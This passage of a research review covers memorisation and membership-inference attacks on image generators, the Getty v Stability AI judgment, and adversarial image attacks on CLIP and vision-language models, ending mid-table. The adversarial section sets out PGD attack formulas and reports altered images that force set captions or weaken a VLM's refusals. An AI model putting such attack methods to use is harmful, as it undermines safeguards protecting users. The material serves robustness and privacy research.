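Training reduces a model's error on the images it is trained on. The simplest kind of membership inference therefore measures the model's error on an image and guesses that the image was in the training set if the error is below some threshold. Raising the threshold detects more training images but also wrongly flags more images that were not in the set. Researchers therefore usually fix the false positive rate, often at 1%, and report the percentage of training images the method detects, which would be 1% for random guessing.

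Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, applied such tests to generators that predict an image's visual tokens in sequence. They studied three model families trained on ImageNet, VAR, RAR and MAR, which generate images of a requested class, such as a breed of dog. VAR predicts a coarse version of the whole image first and then finer ones, RAR predicts one token at a time, and MAR uses a small diffusion model to produce its tokens.

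These models learn to generate images both with and without a class label. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave an image's tokens with and without the label, and used the difference as evidence that the image was in the training data. They tested the method on 10,000 training images and 10,000 others. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 94.57% of the training images for VAR-d30, the largest VAR model. The best existing attack on comparable diffusion models detected at most 6.38%.

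Since the two kinds of model faced different attacks, some of this gap could come from a stronger attack rather than greater leakage. Kowalczuk and colleagues checked this by running the same simple error-based attack on both. It did better than chance on the autoregressive models but not on the diffusion models. This supports their conclusion, though a stronger attack might still succeed on the diffusion models. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that autoregressive models reveal more because they give an explicit probability for every token, and each probability carries some information about the training data. MAR, whose tokens come from a diffusion process, was much harder to attack, and the highest detection rate in that family was 3.40%.

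Model size also made a large difference. In the VAR family, detection rose from 3.05% for a model with 310 million parameters to 94.57% for VAR-d30, which has 2.1 billion. Among the diffusion models, vulnerability was more closely related to how long the model had trained.

Even with a detection rate of 94.57%, most of the images the attack flags can be false positives when few of the candidates were in the training set. If a model trained on 100 of 100,000 candidate photographs, the attack would correctly flag about 95 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 999 others, so only about one in twelve flagged photographs would be a training image.

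The owner of an image collection can get stronger evidence by combining the results from several images, a method called dataset inference. The owner tests whether the suspect images have higher membership scores, on average, than similar images that the model certainly did not train on. Four suspect images were enough to reach statistical significance at the 1% level for VAR-d30, while the diffusion models required at least 200. The two sets of images must be alike in other respects, since any other difference could produce a false result.

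### Completing an image the attacker already has

Kowalczuk and colleagues also recovered 698 training images from VAR-d30, using 5,000 generated pictures. They contrast this with the 175 million pictures that Nasr and colleagues needed, but the two attacks have very different starting conditions.

To attack VAR-d30, the researchers convert each training image into tokens, feed all of them into the model, and count how many it predicts correctly in a single step. They keep the five most accurately predicted images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which makes 5,000 candidates. For each candidate, they give the model the first part of the token sequence and let it generate the rest, always taking the most probable token. A separate network scores how similar the result is to the original, and the researchers count the image as memorised if the score is at least 0.75.

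The attacker therefore supplies part of the image and uses the whole image to decide whether to target it. Nasr and colleagues' definition of extraction excludes this, because it does not allow the algorithm to receive the image as input. In their terms, the attack on VAR-d30 is closer to reconstruction.

| Model | What the attacker supplied | Images tried | Images recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Captions of the most duplicated images | 350,000 | 109 |
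| Imagen | Captions of the most duplicated images | 1,000 | 23 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Captions of the most unusual images | 10,000 | 0 |
| Imagen | Captions of the most unusual images | 500 | 3 |
| VAR-d30 | Part of each image | 5,000 | 698 |
| RAR-XXL | Part of each image | 5,000 | 36 |
| MAR-H | Part of each image | 5,000 | 5 |

The 698 images are still good evidence of memorisation. A model that had learned only general patterns could complete half a picture plausibly, but would be unlikely to reproduce the particular objects in the missing half. The method also did not reproduce images from ImageNet's validation set, on which the models had not trained. Many of the recovered pictures had unusual backgrounds, and the researchers suspect that being given part of such a background leads the model to reproduce the one training image that contained it. Five of the images came from both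 VAR-d30 and RAR-XXL, which suggests that some pictures are easier to memorise whatever the model. The researchers recovered no images from the smaller models in any of the three families.

The practical threat is narrower than the number suggests, because an attacker who already has the complete image learns nothing new by recovering it. The danger is greater for someone whose photograph has circulated only cropped or partly covered, but the experiment did not test whether an attacker could find the right candidates from fragments alone. A photographer who wants to prove that a model stored a picture already has the original, so needing it is no obstacle.

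These attacks also need access that a company can withhold. The attack on VAR-d30 uses the model's probabilities for individual tokens, which the researchers could read because the developers had released the model. The attack on Stable Diffusion began with its public training data. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, could check their results on Imagen, whose training data is private, but could not publish the recovered pictures. Their counts cover early versions of two diffusion models, and those of Kowalczuk and colleagues cover research models trained on ImageNet. Neither set of counts gives a rate for later commercial generators such as GPT-Image-1 or Imagen 4. Such a generator could memorise less because its developer removed duplicates, or more because it is larger, and outsiders who don't know its training captions would have trouble telling which.

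### Getty Images v Stability AI

In a footnote, Nasr and colleagues caution that engineers and lawyers disagree about whether a network that can produce near-copies "contains" its training data. The English High Court considered a version of that question in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, sued Stability AI for using millions of its pictures without permission to train Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's judgment of 4 November deals with only part of that complaint.

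By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about training, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and its claim about the model's outputs, because Stability had blocked the prompts in question. Its remaining copyright claim was about importing. English law forbids a business to import an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy", and an imported article can qualify if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy even if it held no photographs, because training it had involved copying Getty's photographs onto servers, which would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the United Kingdom.

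The judge accepted that an "article" need not be a physical object, because the law has to cover newer ways of storing work, such as cloud storage. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy. She relied on an earlier case in which a memory chip held copied data for a fraction of a second, and the court treated the chip as an infringing copy only while it held the data. Training had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but in her view they had never held a Getty photograph, only the product of patterns learned from many images. She therefore dismissed the claim.

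The court heard evidence about memorisation but did not decide the case on it. Both sides' technical experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can output nearly identical copies of training images, most likely because those images are repeated in the training data. For the memorisation of images with 200 to 3,000 duplicates, they cited "the Carlini study", apparently the paper by Nasr and colleagues, which Nicholas Carlini co-authored. But Getty did not contend that the weights contained copies of its photographs, and the judge noted that there was no evidence that the model had memorised any of them.

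One expert, Professor Brox, also argued that the weights of the first versions of Stable Diffusion cannot hold all the training images, because they fit in a file of 3.44 gigabytes while the LAION-5B dataset takes up about 220 terabytes. This is correct, but the weights could still store a few images. At 100 kilobytes each, the 109 images that Nasr and colleagues recovered would need about 11 megabytes, or 0.3% of the file. The experts themselves told the court that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and a small part to memorise individual images.

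*The judgment in Getty Images v Stability AI*, a summary by the law firm Bristows, calls the judgment a strong finding that reduces AI models' liability for copyright infringement. That is fair for the great majority of training images, which no one has extracted, but the court did not have to decide what would follow if a claimant showed that a model could reproduce a particular photograph almost exactly.

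Getty won part of its trade mark claim. Stable Diffusion sometimes added a distorted version of Getty's watermark to new pictures, including one generated from the prompt "photo of two girls hugging". The experts explained that the model was trained on many different photographs with the same watermark, so it learned the watermark separately from any one photograph. If a single watermarked picture had been repeated many times in the training data, the model would have memorised the whole picture. A generated image with the watermark need not be close to any training image, so a test for extraction could miss it even though the model has reproduced something specific from its training data. Stability began filtering watermarked images out of the training data with version 1.2, but the experts agreed that no such filter catches everything.

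The High Court gave a second ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), on 16 December. The judge allowed Getty to appeal on the copyright point, which no court had considered before for an AI model, and refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. She also had the order record that Getty had abandoned its claims about training and outputs, so that no one could later suggest the court had decided them. The appeal went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, a commentary by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

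A German court has since reached the opposite conclusion about a music generator. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the regional court in Munich ruled against Suno in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians. The court held that a model contains a copy of a song if the song can be extracted from it, and compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which also stores an imperfect version of the original. The Freelance describes this as a direct contradiction of the English ruling, but the courts had different evidence as well as different views of what a copy is. The Munich court heard research on extracting training data and found that the model had memorised the songs at issue, whereas Getty had not shown that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of its photographs.

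## Theory and training experiments on when generators memorise

Extraction attacks show that generators store some of their training images, but not why they store only those. The training task makes this harder to explain, because a diffusion model that performed it perfectly would produce only copies of its training images.

### Why a perfect model would only copy

Training mixes an image x with random noise ε, and the network predicts the noise from the mixture. In the notation of Nasr and colleagues, the error on one image is

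L = ‖ε − f(√a · x + √(1−a) · ε, t)‖²

Here f is the network, t is the noise step, and a falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (pure noise). Training lowers this error, averaged over all training images, noise steps and random draws of noise.

Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the clean image, since removing the noise from the mixture leaves the image. The prediction with the lowest average error is a weighted average of every clean image that could have produced the mixture. During training, the only candidates are the training images themselves. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, write the best prediction for a noisy picture y as

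D(y) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² ÷ 2σ²)

where the xᵢ are the training images, σ is the noise level and the weights add up to 1. Suppose y is at distance 1.0 from training image A and 1.2 from training image B. When σ is 1, the prediction is a blend of 55% A and 45% B. When σ is 0.2, it is 99.6% A. Generation ends at very low noise, where the nearest training image has almost all the weight, so the finished picture is a copy.

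A classifier can fit its training labels perfectly and still do well on new images, but *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) points out that a generator with a perfect fit cannot produce anything new. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) likewise concludes that a real model's errors keep it from reproducing its training images exactly. Marion and Wu sort the proposed explanations for why generators do not always memorise into three families: the network is too small to store the data, its architecture favours smooth or local patterns, or training stops before it reaches the perfect fit.

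### Two training times

The best-developed explanation concerns when training stops. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At intervals they generated 10,000 pictures and measured their quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. They counted a picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

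Quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images, n. Bonnaire and colleagues call this time τ_gen. Copies appeared only after a later time, τ_mem, of roughly 300n steps. The following illustration uses these rounded figures.

| Training images (n) | Good pictures from (τ_gen) | Copies from (τ_mem) | Steps in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
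| 2,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 | 500,000 |

Doubling the number of training images, n, doubles the number of steps before the model starts copying them (τ_mem) but doesn't change the number it needs to generate good images (τ_gen). The period in which it generates good images without copying therefore grows from 200,000 steps to 500,000. With fewer than about 333 training images, the model would start copying before it could generate good images. These constants apply only to this network and training method.

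Bonnaire and colleagues found that τ_mem grew in proportion to n even when they used every image at every training step, so the growth is not simply because each image in a larger dataset comes up less often. In Marion and Wu's experiments, with batches of 16 to 128 images, memorisation began after a fixed number of passes through the data. If that rule held for batches containing the whole dataset, τ_mem would not depend on n, contrary to Bonnaire and colleagues' result, so the rule presumably fails at some larger batch size.

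Bonnaire and colleagues also derived the two times mathematically for a simplified network. Its first layer is random and fixed, so only its second layer learns, and the data follow a bell curve in every direction. The numbers of images, pixels and parameters grow without limit in fixed proportions. Under these assumptions, the training equation splits into parts that the network learns at different speeds. It learns the overall distribution quickly, in a time that does not depend on n, and the details of individual images slowly, in a time proportional to n. In this model, if n is large enough relative to the number of parameters, the network can't memorise the images however long it trains.

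Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, give an intuition for why memorisation is slow. To copy its training data, a network has to learn a sharp correction around each image that pulls nearby noisy pictures towards it, and networks learn smooth patterns faster than sharp ones. The researchers found the same proportional rule in models with half a billion parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10.

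They also trained two models on 2,048 celebrity faces each, with no images in common, and generated pictures from both using the same starting noise. Before τ_mem, the two models produced nearly identical faces. After it, each model's pictures moved towards its own training set. This is strong evidence that a model learns what faces have in common before it learns particular photographs.

Larger networks go through both stages sooner. When Bonnaire and colleagues doubled the width of their network, τ_gen and τ_mem both halved. A larger network may therefore have memorised more after a fixed number of steps, but stopping training as soon as quality levels off avoids this extra memorisation. They tested only networks with 1 to 16 million parameters, far fewer than commercial generators have. Marion and Wu tested networks with up to 201 million parameters and also found that larger ones memorised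 sooner, though these reached better quality before they began to memorise.

### Repeated and unusual images

Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that dataset size keeps large generators from memorising, since with so many images τ_mem exceeds any reasonable training budget. This explanation is convincing for a typical image, but the mathematical theory assumes that training images are independent draws from one distribution. Web collections break this assumption because they repeat some images many times.

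An image with m copies among n training examples has m times the weight of a unique image in the formula for the best prediction. The theory does not cover duplicates, but if the time to memorise an image depends on its share of the data, an image repeated 1,000 times among a billion would be memorised about as early as a unique image among a million. That would explain how Stable Diffusion can produce mostly new pictures and still copy some heavily repeated ones.

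Controlled training experiments support the idea. López Amado and colleagues repeated 64 CIFAR-10 images between 2 and 800 times each and trained a model on the enlarged set. The repeated images made up about a fifth of the training examples, but 16,605 of 50,000 generated images, about a third, were copies of them. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) similarly reports a model that memorised a duplicated subset of its training data and generalised from the rest.

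López Amado and colleagues devised a test that can detect a stored image even if the model never generates it. They start from the image, fix a noise level, and repeatedly feed the model's output back in. The higher the noise level at which the output stays close to the image, the more firmly the model has stored it. They proved that, for a perfect model, this level rises in proportion to the image's distance from its neighbours, so unusual images are stored more firmly, but it rises only very slowly with the number of copies.

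They then added images from other collections to 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Among 100,000 generated pictures, the only copies were of images added about eight times or more. The storage test, set to give 5% false alarms, could detect coloured digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 pictures, after a single appearance. Among added images that the model never generated, the test flagged 88% of the digits and 26% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Searching a model's output can therefore miss much of what the model has stored.

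*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) seems to contradict this, because it reports that copies of common examples appear first. But the study measured when each example first appeared in the output, and a model rarely generates an unusual picture even if it has stored it. The study also found that models reproduced parts of training examples before whole ones, so a search for complete copies may detect memorisation late.

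### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Nasr and colleagues ran their controlled experiments in 2023, before most of this theory existed. They trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and generated 65,536 images from each, about a million in total. To avoid false matches between plain images, such as blue skies, they counted a training image as recovered only if a generated image was unusually close to it compared with the 50 nearest training images.

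Across all 16 models combined, they recovered 1,280 different images, or 2.5% of the dataset. When they generated the same number of pictures from a single published model trained on all of CIFAR-10, they recovered 301 images, or 0.6%. Some of the matches may be false. When Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the same measure to another CIFAR-10 model in *SolidMark*, the closest matches were mostly blurry pictures of nearly one colour that were not real copies.

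As with the autoregressive generators, different models reproduced some of the same images. A generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator that trains against a second network, reproduced 361 images. Of these, 244 were among the 1,280, when only about ten would be expected by chance. In *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models*, Hasegawa and Yasuda (2025) devised a score for how easily a model reproduces an image, and found that the images with the highest scores tended to have simple compositions.

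Membership inference exposed far more of the training set than extraction did. Nasr and colleagues ran this attack by comparing a model's error on an image with the errors of other models, some trained with that image and some without it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack detected 71% of the training images. It worked best at intermediate noise levels, because any model can clean up a slightly noisy image and none can recover one that is almost pure noise. Kaiser and Kollmann later found that the gap between performance on training images and on new ones also appears at intermediate noise levels.

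### Better quality or longer training

When Nasr and colleagues repeated the attack over the course of training, detection rose from 7% to nearly 100% as FID improved. They concluded that stronger diffusion models may be less private. But the better models were later versions of the same models, so they had also trained for longer. The experiment can't show whether better quality or longer training caused the increase.

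Other results suggest that memorisation comes from long training relative to the size of the dataset. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, quality stopped improving well before copies appeared, so better quality can't explain the later rise in copying. Marion and Wu found that more training data improved quality and delayed memorisation, the opposite of what a direct link between quality and leakage would predict. In Nasr and colleagues' own comparison of published models, a GAN and a diffusion model had the same FID of 2.9, but the researchers recovered 150 images from the GAN and 301 from the diffusion model, so quality alone does not determine leakage.

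These results concern copying, but membership inference can succeed before a model copies anything. The attack exploits the gap between a model's error on training images and its error on new ones, and Bonnaire and colleagues found that this gap opened before any copies appeared. The models with 71% detection had stopped training at their best FID. A clearer test would be to train models on datasets of different sizes, stop them all at the same quality, and compare detection rates.

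### How a prompt brings back a training image

CIFAR-10 models have no text prompts. In text-to-image models, the prompt is what leads to a particular stored picture. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, trace this process through a standard technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the model predicts the finished image twice, with and without the prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference:

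guided prediction = g × (prediction with prompt) + (1 − g) × (prediction without prompt)

The guidance scale g was 7.5 in their tests. At the first step the input is pure noise, so the prediction without the prompt is close to μ, the average of all the training images. If the model has a very low training error on a particular prompt and its image x*, the prediction with the prompt is already close to x*. The guided prediction is then about μ + g(x* − μ), which exaggerates the differences between x* and the average.

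This result shapes the input to the next step, so the prediction without the prompt starts from a picture that already contains traces of x* and can also move towards x*. If both predictions reach x* by the last step, the exaggeration cancels out, because g·x* + (1 − g)·x* = x*, and the output is a copy.

Kim and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 446 prompts from Webster's list of suspected copies. For 135 prompts, at least one of 20 generated pictures closely matched the training image. With these prompts, the model's prediction was closer to the training image from the first step and soon moved closer still. With the other 311, it typically moved further away. But the explanation assumes the model already has a very low error on one prompt and its image, so it describes how the model retrieves a memorised picture, not why it memorised it.

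Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, trace much of the prompt's influence to padding. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder, which turns every prompt into 77 embeddings. An embedding for an end-of-text marker follows those for the prompt, and padding fills the remaining positions. CLIP's training directly adjusts only the end-of-text embedding to represent the whole caption. Version 1.4 pads by repeating the end-of-text marker, so the image generator receives many near-copies of this summary. All previously reported memorised prompts had fewer than 40 tokens (words or parts of words), leaving room for more than 30 near-copies.

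Kim and No took 458 prompts that reliably reproduced a training image and set parts of the text input to zero. They scored how closely each new picture matched the original output, with 1 meaning a perfect match, and counted any score above 0.5 as a copy.

| Embeddings set to zero | Average similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| End-of-text only | 0.95 |
| The prompt's own words | 0.42 |
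| All padding | 0.07 |
| End-of-text and all padding | 0.04 |

Removing the end-of-text embedding alone changed little, because its near-copies remained in the padding. Removing all the padding gave a low score, but this is weaker evidence because the removal often damages the whole picture. Replacing the padding with exclamation marks was a better test, since it reduced similarity to 0.14 with little loss of quality.

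Kim and No also argue that padding explains why Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a neutral padding token, makes far fewer exact copies of training images. Other researchers had credited the removal of duplicates from the training data. Version 2.1 differs from version 1.4 in both respects, so comparing them can't show which change reduced copying. Padding can't explain memorisation in general, because the CIFAR-10 models memorised images without any text. It more likely strengthens the link between a caption and an image the model has already stored.

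### Four remedies and their costs

Removing duplicates is the simplest remedy. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, retrained, and recovered 986 images instead of 1,280, a fall of 23%. They expect a larger effect on web-scale data, where repetition is more extreme. Deduplication requires searching for duplicates and shrinks the training set, here by about a tenth. It would not have prevented the extraction of the three images from Imagen that appeared only once in the training data.

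If the dataset is large, a developer can stop training early without losing image quality. Favero and colleagues trained a model on 16,384 images and stopped it at τ_mem, when it had its best FID, 5.4, and a copy rate of 0% among 32,768 generated pictures. With a small dataset, a developer would have to stop before the pictures were good. A rate of 0% also doesn't rule out rare copies, because it may be rounded. Nasr and colleagues found about one newly recovered image per 800 generated pictures, which would round to 0%. And if the model memorises repeated images sooner, a stopping time chosen for the whole dataset comes too late for them.

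The developer also needs a way to recognise when training reaches τ_mem. FID is unreliable for this because, as copying began, it stayed flat in Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments but got worse in Favero and colleagues' experiments. Comparing the model's error on training images with its error on images kept out of training gives a clearer signal.

Altering the text input at generation time requires no retraining. When Kim and No changed the padding and zeroed the end-of-text embedding, average similarity fell to 0.08. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, scores fell only from 0.35 to 0.34 for how well the picture matched the prompt and from 5.47 to 5.42 for visual appeal. Generation time barely changed. However, the method doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who runs an openly released model can undo it.

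Kriplani and colleagues added a grey border of random brightness to each of 5,000 training images and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. They then had the model fill in the border around each picture. Since the picture gives no clue to the brightness, a model that matches it more often than chance must have memorised which border went with which picture. Four earlier methods of altering prompts did not meaningfully change the number of memorised borders, although other researchers had reported that the same methods reduced similarity to training images by 4% to 16%. The border test makes this result more likely, because the model receives most of the training image and depends less on the prompt. The result shows that the images are still in the model, but not that users would receive as many copies as before. Kriplani and colleagues did not test the change to the padding.

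Differential privacy is the only one of the four remedies with a mathematical guarantee, which limits how much any single training image can affect the finished model. Adding or removing one image can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The usual method caps each image's influence on every training step and then adds noise.

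Nasr and colleagues tried differentially private training on CIFAR-10, and it failed every time, even with ε at about 50. At that setting the permitted factor is roughly 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee would have meant almost nothing even if training had worked. Training also failed when they only capped the influence of each image or only added noise. They cite other researchers who trained small diffusion models this way without much loss of quality, so the failure may be specific to their code and settings. The guarantee also weakens when images are repeated, because an image that appears 100 times has an effective ε 100 times as large. A developer who uses differential privacy would therefore still need to remove duplicates first.

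## Experiments with adversarial images

Adversarial images exploit the way a model handles pictures it has not seen before. For example, a user could alter a banned photograph until an automatic moderation system accepts it, although people can still see what it shows. Researchers measure this risk by running such attacks themselves, under different assumptions about what the attacker knows.

### How a bounded attack works

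In most experiments the attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the attacker's goal against a VLM as

δ* = arg max L(θ; x + δ, p, y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, p the question or instruction, y the correct answer and θ the model's weights. The loss L is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The attacker looks for the change δ that maximizes the loss, and the condition on the right limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε.

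Most image files store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255. A budget of ε = 8/255 allows each stored value to change by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 must stay between 92 and 108. With ε = 2/255, it must stay between 98 and 102, a change that people can hardly see.

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), finds δ in small steps:

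xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇L))

The gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. Each step of the attack moves every value by α in the direction that increases the loss, and Proj returns any value that has exceeded the budget to the nearest permitted one. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. A value whose gradient kept the same sign throughout would reach its limit after four steps and stay there.

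This is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the answer is wrong in any way. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead chooses an output and lowers the loss for it. Malik and colleagues tried to make a VLM caption 25 photographs with set sentences, such as "Please Reset Your Password". Nearly every attempt succeeded when the VLM used the ordinary CLIP encoder. Altered images can also make a VLM less likely to refuse harmful requests, but the same researchers found that VLMs with more robust encoders produced much less toxic text under such attacks.

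### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, which a white-box attacker has and a black-box attacker does not. According to *TTP* (2025), a black-box attacker either sends the model many queries or prepares the image on a different model, hoping the image will also fool the target.

Many real systems are partly public, because a company may keep its model private but build it on a published encoder. Liu and colleagues studied CLIP alongside DenseCLIP, an object detector derived from it. When they attacked CLIP with PGD, the share of searches in which it ranked a correct match first fell from 46.2% to 0.1%, but the same images lowered the detector's score only from 24.0 to 20.3. Images optimised against the detector reduced its score to zero and left CLIP at 42.1%. An attack designed to fool both reduced the detector's score to 5.1 and CLIP's to 0.2%. This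 shows that a single altered image can defeat quite different systems built on the same encoder, but the attack used the weights of both models, so it doesn't show that an attacker could fool a hidden one.

Studies of defences often assume a third kind of attacker, who has the model's weights but doesn't know how the operator alters an image before the model receives it. Malik and colleagues call this a black-box setting too. That label makes the defence look better than it should, because an attacker who knew about the defence could prepare for it, although an attacker without the weights would have much less to work with.

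### Thirty-six models and visible alterations

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Using no gradients and setting no limit on the size of the change, they made the same kinds of visible alteration for every model: random shifts in colour, contrast and brightness; two families of semi-transparent geometric patterns; artificial backgrounds behind cut-out objects; and noise, blur and weather effects. They also tested the models on paintings, sketches and other renditions of familiar objects. Each model's overall attack success rate (ASR) is the average over these six categories.

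A line fitted to the results gives

ASR = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

The fit predicts an attack success rate (ASR) of about 36% for models trained on 1.2 million images and about 23% for those trained on 22 billion, a fall of about 13 points for an 18,000-fold increase in data. A similar fit for model size predicts about the same fall, 13.4 points, for a tenfold increase in parameters.

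Larger models usually train on more images, however, and the two had a correlation of 0.59 in this sample. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of ten times more data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of a tenfold larger model was still 12.5 points. Most of the apparent benefit of data was probably a benefit of model size. Differences in architecture and training among the 36 models also confound the effect of size.

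DINOv2-G had the lowest overall attack success rate, 10.3%, compared with the roughly 30% that the data formula predicts for its 142 million curated training images. The DINOv2 family allows a better comparison of model sizes because all four models trained on the same image collection. The second family of patterns fooled the smallest model, with 23 million parameters, on 39.7% of images and the largest, with 1.1 billion, on 8.1%. But the smaller models were distilled from a larger one, so they don't show what a small model would learn on its own.

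PaliGemma shows the risk of relying on the trend. It had the most parameters and the most training images of all 36 models, yet the same patterns fooled it on 51.1% of images. Much of its size is in its language model, and Zimmerli and colleagues had to add a classification layer to it, which may explain some of the weakness. Accuracy also cannot replace these tests. The classifiers BEiT-L and SwinV2-L both score 87.2% on ImageNet, but the first family of patterns had an average ASR of 35.5% against BEiT-L and 9.5% against SwinV2-L.

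The choice of training data can make a model more robust to one alteration and less robust to another. Two CLIP models of the same design had almost the same overall ASR, 24.0% and 24.3%, after training on differently selected collections of 2 to 2.5 billion images. The one trained on more heavily filtered data was more robust to changes in colour and brightness, but the most opaque circle pattern fooled it on 87.7% of images, compared with 77.3% for the other model. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

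The experiments also compared models with people. Six participants sorted 25 images at each of four pattern strengths into ten classes, and the models sorted a larger set of images from the same classes.

| Accuracy | No pattern | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six people, average | 100.0% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
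| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on patterns | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |

The paper concludes that people were more robust at every strength, but its figures support this only for the heavy pattern. With that pattern, the participants made about 10 mistakes in 150 answers, too few to measure a gap of six or seven points precisely. The comparison did not include DINOv2-G, the most robust model in the main study. ResNet-50 and CLIP clearly did worse than people, but it is less certain whether the best models also do.

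The last row shows how much fine-tuning can help without a larger model. Zimmerli and colleagues added a light version of such patterns to half of ResNet-50's training images and fine-tuned it for three passes through the data, which raised its accuracy under the heavy pattern from 26.2% to 87.2%. Accuracy also improved on patterns with other shapes and rotations, but much less on those with new colours, so the model had learned to ignore certain patterns rather than alterations in general.

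### Why the trend need not hold for optimised attacks

Zimmerli and colleagues chose their alterations without looking inside the models, so they measured how often a typical alteration causes an error. An optimised attack instead searches for the worst alteration for one model and one image. A model can become much better at handling typical alterations even though a small, well-chosen change to almost any image would still cause an error.

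An adversarial change to an image can raise a model's loss far more than a random change of the same size. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose that the loss responds equally strongly to each of them and that the effects add up. If an attacker moves every value in the direction that raises the loss, the total is 150,528 times the effect of changing one value. If the directions are random, most effects cancel out and the typical total is only about √150,528, or 388, times that effect. The adversarial change is then about 388 times as powerful, although both changes move every value by the same amount. Real networks don't respond this evenly, but coordinating many tiny changes still gives the attacker an advantage.

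CLIP's results show the same contrast between random and optimised changes. The random shifts in colour, contrast and brightness were often far larger than 8/255 but had an average ASR of only 9.6% against OpenAI's ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked a CLIP model of the same design with an optimised change of at most 2/255, which reduced the model's average accuracy on 11 datasets from 76.4% to 0.0%.

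Zimmerli and colleagues left gradient-based attacks to future research, so their formulas don't predict resistance to such attacks. They cite earlier studies in which larger models resisted optimised attacks better, but those models were trained specifically to do so. On CIFAR-10, for example, robustness grew with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90% accuracy, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people.

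### Robust encoders in vision-language models

Training for resistance usually means adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered images:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, p, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each training image that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The attack has to run again at every training step because each weight update changes which alterations work. Malik and colleagues used three attack steps per training step, so each update took roughly four gradient computations instead of one.

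They built several VLMs to the LLaVA-1.5 design, using the same language model but different encoders. They tested each VLM on 500 images from each of six datasets, two for captioning and four for question answering. Their strongest attack used several reference answers for each image, then targeted the images where it had failed again at higher numerical precision.

The caption results are CIDEr scores, which compare a generated caption with captions people wrote for the same image. CIDEr counts the sequences of one to four words that the captions share and gives more weight to sequences that are rare in the dataset, so a match on "red fox" counts for more than one on "in front of". A score of 0 means no overlap. Scores can exceed 100, and those of good models do on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

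| Encoder and training | Captions, unaltered (CIDEr) | Captions, attacked at 8/255 (CIDEr) | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
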